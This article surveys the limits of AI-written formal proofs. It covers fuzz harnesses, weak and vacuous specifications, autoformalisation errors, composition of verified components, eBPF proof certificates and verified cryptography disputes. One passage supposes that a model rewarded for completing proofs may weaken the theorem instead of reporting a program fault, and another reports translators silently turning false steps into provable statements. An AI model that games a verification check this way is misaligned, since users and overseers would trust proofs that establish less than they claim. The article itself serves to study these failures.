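Lim and colleagues call this trusted base small, while Keles calls it huge. It is small compared with the proofs, and people can examine it once and use it for every library. But Keles is right that it needs checking too, and that a mistake in it could undermine every proof that depends on it. He contrasts this with testing, where anyone can confirm a reported crash by running the program on the same input. A sceptic has no such simple check for a claim about all inputs, so she has to examine the trusted base.

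### What the project did not prove

The theorems concern single-threaded RISC-V programs, which do one thing at a time. The models don't cover the many serious faults that arise only when several threads change the same data at once. The theorems also don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, though the researchers can raise that limit and have Claude repeat the proofs.

A program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers. The program that returns the last element of a list never crashes on a non-empty list, so Claude could prove the same kind of theorem about it. The program would fail only if its harness compared the answer with the rest of the list.

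Other work goes beyond some of these limits. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation follows the format's published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the messaging app Signal's code. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The system worked on machine code for Arm processors, which most phones use.

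No existing test expressed properties like that, so people had to guide an agent in writing the specifications and then approve them. The 6.5 million lines of Lean proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that someone has to trust. People have more to read when a proof must show more than the absence of crashes.

### What proofs cost

Before AI systems could write proofs, few projects had the resources to write them. The best-known project that did is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers needed about two person-years to build it and twenty to verify it. According to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and its complete proof development has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of code.

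Changes also took a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature, they spent around a person-year updating the proofs. Tools that search for proofs automatically save some of this labour, but they can be fragile. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that small, seemingly unrelated edits could make a tool reject code it had previously verified.

Donaldson spent twelve years mainly on formal methods, then turned to fuzzing because it found real bugs in large programs and proofs did not scale. He says that changed with the models of late 2025, in his case Claude Opus 4.5. With AI help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

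The seL4 proof took twenty person-years in the 2000s, and a single project proved 239 programs in 2026, but comparing the two exaggerates how far the cost of proof has fallen. The seL4 team proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash. Lim and colleagues also say that the cost of tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) still needs to come down. A library's proof doesn't carry over automatically to its next release, because the new version compiles to a different program, and someone has to pay for Claude to repair the proof or write another.

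### Are fuzz harnesses the right thing to prove?

Lim and colleagues object to the project's use of fuzzing harnesses as its starting point. Developers write a harness to run random bytes through a library quickly, and it usually calls a few of the library's functions in one fixed order. Other programs may call those functions in many different orders, but a proof about the harness covers only the order it uses.

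Their example is an invented library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a stream of data, reads from it as often as it likes and then closes it. In simplified form, the reading function is:

```
read(len):
    if len > capacity:
        len = capacity       # should be: capacity - position
    copy len bytes, starting at position
    position = position + len
```

The function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but it checks the request against the stream's total capacity. The first read is safe because it starts at position 0, where the bytes remaining equal the capacity. If the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at position 40 and copies another 40 bytes, going 16 bytes past the end.

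The harness for this library opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. Claude could correctly prove that the harness never crashes on any input under 64 MB, but a program that uses the library as intended would trigger the fault on its second read.

Lim and colleagues checked how much the real harnesses leave out in 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the harnesses called only 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. For cJSON, a small library that reads and writes a common data format, the figure was 6.5%. These numbers probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because one public function may call many others internally. They also don't measure whether a harness tries the functions in different orders, and a harness that calls every function may still do so in only one order.

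Some harnesses are faulty. FuzzingBrain (2026) reviewed 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses from 70 projects and filed 53 fixes, 45 of which have been verified or merged. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two real bugs in the libraries.

Lim and colleagues propose *verification harnesses*, which use the input bytes to choose which function to call next. One byte string might mean "open, read, read, close" and another "open, close, open, read". The harness skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash would be the caller's fault. A proof that such a harness never fails would cover every program that follows the rules. AI agents worked out the rules from each library's code and documentation and wrote the harnesses, which the researchers then reviewed. The harnesses called 89.3% of the public functions on average.

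The objection is sound, but it applies to the harnesses and not to the method of proof. The pipeline can already accept a verification harness. The original harnesses also had advantages. They needed no new specifications, which made it practical to cover 123 libraries, and trying to prove things about them exposed hundreds of bugs. Developers often write harnesses for functions that handle files or messages from untrusted sources, where a crash is most dangerous.

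Nobody has yet shown that the alternative works at the same scale. Lim and colleagues published their harnesses as a challenge for others and have not proved them safe. The proofs will be harder because there can be any number of calls, in any order, and each may depend on what earlier calls did. A proof needs an invariant that holds after every legal call. In the example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the capacity, and the faulty function breaks it on the second read. For a real library, the invariant may have to describe many linked pieces of data in memory.

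People also have to trust the new harnesses. If one wrongly excludes a legal order of calls, the proof will miss any fault that depends on that order. The researchers left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each have more than 2,000 public functions, because a harness for either would be too large to review properly. The new harnesses are also useful without proofs, and the researchers found new bugs by using them for ordinary fuzzing.

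## Whether the proof proves what was wanted

A valid proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one the user needed. The first premise, that the check examines what the user requires, therefore needs separate support. Tolmach and Klaus describe two gaps. The formal model may not match the program people run, and the specification may not match what users want the program to do.

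Before proving anything about a program, someone has to choose what to prove. For a queue that several parts of the program use at the same time, they might choose to prove that the queue never misuses memory or that items leave it in the order they arrived. They also have to decide what to assume, such as whether a request for memory can fail. A language model can make all these choices and write the proof. If developers reward the model for finishing the proof, it may learn to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a fault in the program.

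### Models that match the textbook and not the code

Anthropic and Theorem kept their model close to the real program by working on its machine code. For software that runs on many computers at once, engineers more often write a simplified model. Many use TLA+, a language for describing a system as variables and the steps that change them. A tool then explores the states the model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule.

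*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI systems write such models for eleven real systems. In a later SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, the same team recalls asking Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep identical copies of data on several servers. Claude's model had valid syntax and ran without errors, but it was essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

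To catch this, the benchmark records the real system's state before and after each step, then checks whether each model allows the same step. One failure involved ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers and has them elect a leader. The real code keeps only the latest vote from each server. Claude Sonnet's model kept them all, so a server that changed its vote could have two votes counted. The model also rejected messages from a later election round, whereas a real server moves up to that round and then processes the message. A proof that this model never elects two leaders would therefore not show whether ZooKeeper can.

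The leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on obeying the rules the real system should obey. Specula, an agent the same team built for this work, now gets full marks on both. Even full marks cover only the behaviour in the recordings, and in one run, one kind of lock request never appeared in them.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs into models by fixed rules rather than with a language model. Correcting a wrong rule fixes every translation that used it. A check that takes less work is differential testing, which runs the program and the model on the same inputs and treats the program's outputs as correct.

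### Three levels of "verified"

Even with an accurate model, the specification may require too little. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes *preconditions*, which the inputs must meet, and *postconditions*, which the output must meet, marked with the word `ensures`. The verifier then tries to prove that every permitted input leads to a permitted output. It accepts this program for finding the largest number in a list:

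```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The program returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], which the specification permits because it requires only that the result is not negative. The specification would also make the verifier reject a correct program, which would return −2 for [−5, −2].

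Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this weak rule as an example and argue that "verified" can mean three different things:

1. The verifier accepts the program.
2. The proof refers to the specification, meaning that at least one postcondition uses a predicate or function that the specification defines.
3. The specification captures the requirement.

The program above reaches the second level because its postcondition uses `MaxCorrect`. It does not reach the third level, and without the `ensures` line it would reach only the first, leaving the verifier nothing to prove about the result.

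In their first experiment, the researchers reproduced another team's pipeline, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function in the specification. On two harder benchmarks, the verifier accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs, respectively, had such a postcondition.

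Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't show that a specification is empty. A programmer might write `ensures r == 2 * x` directly, which is a meaningful requirement but would fail this test. A predicate that is always true would pass it. More tellingly, 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all. For those, the verifier had established properties such as termination, but nothing general about the programs' answers.

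The programs themselves were mostly good, and 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The researchers blame the use of verifier acceptance as a score, not the pipeline. The example the pipeline gives the model also lacks a postcondition, so the model may have copied its form. The researchers didn't test this explanation or try other models.

The second experiment used the researchers' own pipeline, which rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to its specification. They translated the verified programs into Rust and ran hidden tests:

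| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A weak or mistaken specification could explain these failures, but so could a fault in the translation to Rust or a wrong expected answer in the tests, as in SWE-bench. The researchers did not trace the cause of each failure, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how often the specifications were at fault.

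### Assumptions that nothing can satisfy

A specification can also fail because of its assumptions. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is nine times as large, or 45. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) changed the 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. Because the assumption is never true, the conclusion can never fail, and the false step becomes a theorem that Lean will accept. Given the correct version, Kimina had declared x a real number, which allows 3^x = 5 when x is about 1.465.

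Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*, where a wrong step is translated into a true formal statement. They measured it using 12,784 steps from human-checked solutions. A language model altered each step to make it false, a translator turned both versions into Lean, and a third model tried to prove or disprove the Lean statements. All four translators trained specially for the task silently corrected many of the false steps. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, did so more often than the others on the three harder problem sets. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it much less. The researchers suspect that training translators to produce provable statements also trains them to repair errors, a serious defect in a tool meant to find them.

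A bad translation can pass the benchmark if it happens to be true when the original step is correct and false when the step is wrong. A translator that turned every correct step into "0 = 0" and every wrong one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

When a problem has only one right answer, a formal statement that can be proved with two different answers must be a bad translation. Kimina's statement, for example, is just as easy to prove with 45 or 1,000 in place of 51. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies this idea to 626 problems. Its provers found a proof of some answer for 46% of the formal statements, and proofs of two different answers for 5.4%.

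Programs can have impossible assumptions too. If a precondition required a list to contain an element larger than all its elements, no list would qualify, and every program would meet the specification. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) checks for such assumptions by adding a claim that is always false. If Dafny can prove the claim, the assumptions contradict one another.

### Statements that compile but are unfaithful

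Lean rejects statements with syntax errors or mismatched types, but a statement that compiles can still differ in meaning from the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An agent running GPT-5.2 produced Lean statements that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Three people reviewed all 67 statements that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority confirmed 54 as real errors. So at least 27% of the statements that compiled were wrong.

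According to one textbook statement, a non-empty set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. But Lean's mathematics library gives matrices that have no inverse an "inverse" of zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions without containing the identity. The agent's version was therefore false, although it looks almost the same as the original.

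Showing the agent Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by about 49 percentage points. Nearly half of that gain came from statements that the judges rejected.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 judged 83.3% of each model's statements faithful. Two other AI reviewers looked at the 54 statements that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected. They found only four real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers and so assessed its own work, and nobody checked the statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

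### Trying a specification on wrong answers

Testers can test a specification much as they test a program. They take an input, pair it with right and wrong outputs, and see which pairs the specification accepts. For the list [5, 3, 7], the two halves of the largest-number specification and the weak rule give these results:

| Specification | 7 (right) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
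| Nothing in the list exceeds the result | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| The result occurs in the list | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Both of the last two rules | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, automated this for 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a program that checks outputs. They produced wrong outputs by running faulty versions of the correct programs and by altering correct outputs. The typical problem had about 2,600 wrong outputs.

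The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that human experts had already reviewed. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions, because some contain conditions over infinitely many values, and people had to review the rest. It also cannot reveal a weakness if none of the wrong outputs exploits it.

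Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe and a precondition check to the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. The other programs may still be correct, but their proofs establish less than users might assume.

Preconditions need their own tests, so *VerusEval* (2026) also tries invalid inputs, which the precondition should exclude. It credits a specification for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification accepts the input. Otherwise, a specification could score well by excluding valid inputs.

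Asking a language model whether a specification looks right is easier than checking it with concrete test cases, but less reliable. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications it had written itself and accepted 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong.

### Specifications that allow more than one answer

Testing a specification with wrong outputs requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Silva and colleagues avoid this requirement by asking whether the specification allows more than one output for the same input. They call a specification *weak* if it does and *strong* if it allows exactly one.

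To show that a specification is weak, the tool DafnyCert searches for a second program that also meets it, and an input for which the two programs give different outputs. In one task, the program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The specification requires only that the answer is not negative. DafnyCert replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

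To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a small program that calls the original program twice on the same input, and Dafny must prove that the two results are equal. Dafny can use only the original program's specification in this proof, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows only one result for each input. Anyone with Dafny and a short validation program can recheck either kind of evidence without trusting DafnyCert.

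Silva and colleagues obtained such evidence for 3,910 existing Dafny specifications, 91.3% of them automatically. The ladder specification came from a benchmark in which a language model wrote one supposedly strong and one supposedly weak specification for each problem. In the files with only one program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In a smaller benchmark labelled by human annotators, the evidence contradicted the labels for 20 of 218 specifications, and the annotators had overrated 19 of those 20.

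The same weakness has appeared in IronFleet, a serious piece of verified software that runs across several machines. Its code ignored duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled that part of the code, the system still passed verification. If the requests were payments, the altered system might make the same payment twice.

A strong specification can still be the wrong one. The specification for the largest number in a list of whole numbers is strong, but it doesn't suit a user who wanted the biggest movement. A weak specification may be right if the user would be happy with any result it allows, such as any of several equally short routes through forty towns.

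### Reading the theorem

Because no tool can determine what the user wanted, somebody has to read the specification. Writing it before the code is usually best. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied specifications that language models wrote for faulty programs. When a specification would have let the faulty program pass, it was usually because the code had led the model to write an incorrect specification, rather than one that was merely too weak. With GPT-5.5, this happened in 82% of such cases. Models that wrote tests after seeing faulty code had the same problem.

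Human reading is not very precise either. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers graded the false statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so one saw nothing wrong with it. On a random sample of statements from another system, pairs of reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time.

Keles wants people to stop describing software as "formally verified" and to name the proved properties instead. That would at least tell readers what to examine. "This program never crashes on inputs under 64 MB" is much harder to misunderstand than "this program is verified".

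### A theorem with a one-line statement

Review is easier when the statement is short and many people already understand it. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. Hundreds if not thousands of published results had relied on it, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026).

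The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", each involving up to three true-or-false variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2^n choices. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis is that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), ignoring a factor that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

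Refuting it requires an algorithm that beats 2^(cn) for every such c. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) bounds the exponent of Anthropic's algorithm by a constant times n log log n / √(log n). Divided by n, this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any such c.

Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean. A sceptic can leave the proof to the checker and read only the theorem and its definitions, paying most attention to the definition of running time. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a machine that can multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in a single step could solve 3-SAT quickly. A definition that allowed such steps would make the theorem true but irrelevant.

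Most software specifications are much harder to review. Those for the Signal proofs are far longer and lack decades of published discussion. The refutation also has support from outside Lean. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites another refutation, from November, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which they call elementary.

Even here, the theorem may not be what a particular user wants. *Lowered crossover points* calculates that no algorithm of the same type would beat existing ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The refutation therefore doesn't help a company that needs a faster way to schedule deliveries.

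## How verified parts can be combined

A proof usually covers only one part of a larger system, even when it establishes exactly what the user wanted. Developers prove a sorting routine or a message parser correct and then connect it to other code, much of it written by strangers. Each proof assumes something about the inputs its part will receive and the machine it will run on. The fourth premise, that people use what the checker examined under the conditions the check assumed, therefore depends largely on the other parts.

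A *contract* states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees in return. The preconditions and postconditions in Dafny and in Verus, the verifier for Rust, are contracts. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Verus uses them. When one function calls another, Verus checks that the called function's precondition holds and then assumes its postcondition, without examining its code. The researchers took 849 proof tasks from eight real systems and deleted the bodies of all the functions that each task relied on, because the contracts were enough. The contracts can still be a lot to read, as an average task contained 496 lines of specification.

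### The rule of composition

Suppose part 1 guarantees G1 whenever assumption A1 holds, and part 2 guarantees G2 whenever assumption A2 holds. If G1 implies A2, connecting the two parts gives a system that guarantees G2 whenever A1 holds.

For example, a sorter might pass its output to a *binary search*, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the number.

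| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter | A1: the input is a list of whole numbers | G1: the output has the same elements, in ascending order |
| Binary search | A2: the list is in ascending order | G2: it returns a position of the number, or "not found" if the list doesn't contain it |

G1 includes ascending order, so it implies A2, and the combined program can search any list of whole numbers. Nobody has to read the sorter's code to know this. If someone later writes a faster sorter with the same contract, the proof about the search still applies.

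The user also needs the other half of G1, that the elements stay the same, even though A2 doesn't require it. A sorter that always returned an empty list would satisfy A2, and the search would correctly report "not found" every time. That result would satisfy G2, which covers only the list the search receives, but the user wants to know about the list she supplied.

Two parts can also meet their own contracts and still fail when combined. Suppose the sorter treats numbers as text and guarantees alphabetical order. It correctly turns [9, 10, 2] into [10, 2, 9], because "1" comes before "2". A search for 10 checks the middle element, 2, moves right, checks 9 and reports "not found". The result is wrong because the search requires ascending numerical order, which the sorter doesn't guarantee.

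The rule also needs a starting point. If each of two servers is guaranteed to start once the other is running, both meet their contracts even if neither ever starts.

### A search that failed on very long lists

Programmers often forget to write down what they assume about the machine. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library had contained a fault for about nine years. The version in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known book by Jon Bentley, had the same fault, although Bentley had proved it correct and then tested it. The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

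```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Here `low` and `high` are the first and last positions the search still has to consider. A Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion elements and the number being searched for is in the upper half. After one step, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum wraps around to −2,044,967,297. The program halves this and tries to read the element at position −1,022,483,648. In Java the program then stops with an error, and in C the result is unpredictable.

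Bentley's reasoning was correct for whole numbers of any size. The search assumes that adding two positions gives their true sum, but 32-bit arithmetic guarantees this only up to a limit. The fault appears once a list has more than about a billion elements, a length Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s.

One repair is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`, in which no intermediate result exceeds `high`. Another is to keep the old line and add a maximum length to the contract, so that every caller must prove its list is short enough. Verus would have exposed the problem, because it requires a proof that machine arithmetic does not overflow. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so Bentley's argument would hold there. Bloch concluded that programmers need testing as well as proof. His suggested repair for C relied on behaviour that the language standard leaves undefined, and he corrected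 it two years later.

### One hundred parts that are probably right

If each of 100 components is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For the whole system to have a 99% chance of being free of faults, each component would have to be right with probability of about 0.9999.

The result changes if the faults are not independent. If the components are either all correct or all wrong, because one author misunderstood something basic, the chance that all are correct is 0.99. If no two components are ever faulty together, that chance can be as low as zero. Shared errors are bad in a pair of checkers, because one should catch what the other misses, but they do less harm in a system that needs every component, because a single fault may be enough to break it.

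Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this multiplication. If one proof checker has verified all 100 components and there is a 1% chance that it is unsound, the risk from the checker is still 1% in total, though it affects all the proofs at once. The risk from the contracts still grows with the number of components, because somebody had to write all 100 and each may be wrong in its own way.

Most programs also depend on libraries that nobody has proved correct. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) describes a method for proving that a program is correct if the contracts for its libraries are correct. The contracts are tested but not proved. When a language model proposed the contracts, the method succeeded for 38 of 43 programs.

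A less demanding option is to describe each function in ordinary English and have a model reason from the descriptions. In preliminary results from *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 96 wrong verdicts on 1,711 test programs with this method, down from 153 with a method that did not divide up the programs. With a smaller Qwen model, wrong verdicts rose from 107 to 168. According to the paper, a mistake in one description can grow as the model combines it with others.

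### Accepting a part from a stranger

In 1997, George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code* for cases where the recipient of a program doesn't trust its supplier. The supplier sends the program with a certificate, a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never touching memory outside its own. The recipient checks the proof before running the program. As Xavier Leroy explains in *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), the recipient then doesn't have to trust either the supplier or the compiler. The certificate can leave out steps if it includes enough hints for a specialised checker to rebuild the proof with little computation. Java uses a limited form of this idea when it checks the types in compiled code before running it.

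Linux has a current use for proof-carrying code. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, where one bad memory access could compromise the whole machine. The kernel analyses each program before loading it, but the analysis is crude and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two consecutive records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes u bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − u, so the two always fit. The kernel's analysis finds that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800, but it doesn't track how they are related. It concludes that the second record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

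An earlier project, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), lets a proof settle such cases. The kernel generates the condition under which the memory access would go wrong. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that this condition can never be true, and the kernel checks the proof. The proof for the two records has 33 steps and, with the formulas it uses, fits in 852 bytes. The kernel has to trust BCF's checker, about 5,000 lines of C, but not the solver.

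### Thirteen faults in a proof checker

Cai and colleagues set out to build Keel, a verified replacement for that checker, and in the process found 13 faults in the original. For some kinds of proof step, BCF's checker accepted the equation in the certificate without checking it. These kinds made up 7.2% of all the steps for the program files that BCF's developers had used in their evaluation. Other faults made the kernel read or write memory that it shouldn't.

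One faulty rule contains the same mistake as the binary search. It assumes that multiplying two numbers by the same positive number preserves their order, which is true of ordinary whole numbers but not of 8-bit arithmetic. There, values run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. This means 64 is greater than 0, but 64 × 2 is less than 0 × 2. Because anything follows from a false statement like that, Cai and colleagues could use the rule to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts for any condition the kernel needs proved. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check. A kernel with Keel rejects the forged certificates.

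The researchers described Keel's checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the dangerous condition is impossible. They then proved that the C version, about 6,600 lines long, accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, the two largest of which total about 65,000 lines.

Keel calls seven functions in the rest of the kernel, and its proof relies on their contracts. The contracts for functions that allocate memory allow any request to fail, so the proof has to show that Keel behaves safely after every possible failure. The proof also shows that Keel's running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input, so a small malicious certificate can't stall the kernel.

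On 1,588 real program files, a kernel with Keel made the same decisions as one with BCF's checker, and Keel checked the certificates 1.3 times as fast overall. Users still have to trust the C compiler and the kernel's own analysis, among other things. If the analysis produces the wrong condition, Keel will correctly check a proof of that wrong condition.

### Building on CompCert, seL4 and Mathlib

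Verified software is most useful when other people can build on it. To check their model of C, Cai and colleagues compared it with the one in CompCert, a C compiler that Leroy's team proved correct in Rocq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert originally took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

CompCert's theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. If someone also proves that the source program meets its specification, the two theorems together show that the compiled program meets it too. CertiRocq, a verified compiler for a different style of programming, produces code that CompCert can compile, so its proofs can be combined with CompCert's in the same way. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how a CertiRocq developer had Claude Opus 4.6 write a 7,800-line proof for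 one of the compiler's stages in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand, though Claude could use it as a model.

CompCert's guarantee excludes programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, and CompCert will faithfully compile a program that contains a wrong formula. The proof also does not cover the assembler and linker, which produce the final file. But researchers who tested C compilers with Csmith found that CompCert's verified stages had none of the optimisation faults they had found in the other compilers.

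The seL4 kernel guarantees that one program cannot interfere with another unless the system's designers have allowed it. In a US military research programme, engineers used seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter, which also ran an ordinary Linux system for the camera. Attackers who started with full control of that Linux system could not break out of it. So the designers did not have to prove anything about Linux to protect the other software from it. But seL4's proof assumes that the hardware works as documented, and it doesn't rule out information leaks through the timing of operations. Nor does it show that the programs running on seL4 work correctly.

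Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists several collections of test problems for AI provers that researchers have built on it. A mathematician can use any theorem in Mathlib without reading the proof, because Lean has checked it. Users still have to read the definitions, since some are unexpected. For example, Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero. A theorem about Mathlib's real numbers also doesn't automatically apply to the rounded fractions that a computer uses, for much the same reason that Bentley's argument didn't apply to 32-bit integers.

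### A rocket with an older rocket's software

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its engineers had reused the system that measured position and movement on Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The Ariane 4 team had not protected this conversion against overflow, partly to save processor time and because the value could not get that large on Ariane 4's flight path.

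Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4 in the unit that measured its motion, but it built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A value that depended on this speed became too large for the 16-bit number the software tried to convert it to. The conversion failed, and the measuring unit shut down. The backup unit was running the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

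The official inquiry found that the routine served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. It also found that the unit's specification did not include the new rocket's flight path, so nobody had tested the unit on it. The reused software was right for the rocket it was designed for. A written contract limiting the horizontal value would have given the Ariane 5 team a specific limit to check.

### Faults around verified cryptography

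In 2026, a dispute arose over libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library in Rust, which contains both verified and unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that no proof covered. One of these concerned the order in which different versions of the code stored bytes, and it caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another could make the software reuse a number that must never repeat. Kobeissi argues that projects give false assurance when they don't make clear where their proofs stop.

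Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan gave the company's side in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He says that libcrux is still a pre-release library and that its documentation records which modules have proofs. He admits that he introduced one of the faults himself, in code that never ran on the machines he used for testing. In his experience, bugs in verified libraries usually turn up in the unverified code around them. His main example is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code and added 1,800 lines of unverified support code. Over nine years, users more commonly found bugs in those 1,800 lines, though the developers twice had to correct a specification.

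Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one that the proofs should have caught. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), responded by reporting three bugs. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers, and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. Kobeissi later added a fourth, in a specification for the signature scheme ML-DSA.

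These four errors are troubling despite their small number. They were in specifications and proofs, so they don't by themselves show that the running code gave wrong answers. But one ML-KEM specification contained a wrong constant, so either the code had the same mistake or no complete proof connected the code to the specification. In both cases, users got less assurance from the proof than they had reason to expect.

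According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen fixed two other faults in March, both in the running code for ML-DSA. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post very critical of Cryspen, quotes Bhargavan as conceding of the company's public warnings, "we did not do great with these advisories". Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, so the problem is not limited to one company. He reports large differences in how the two projects document the limits of their proofs and rerun the proofs after changes.

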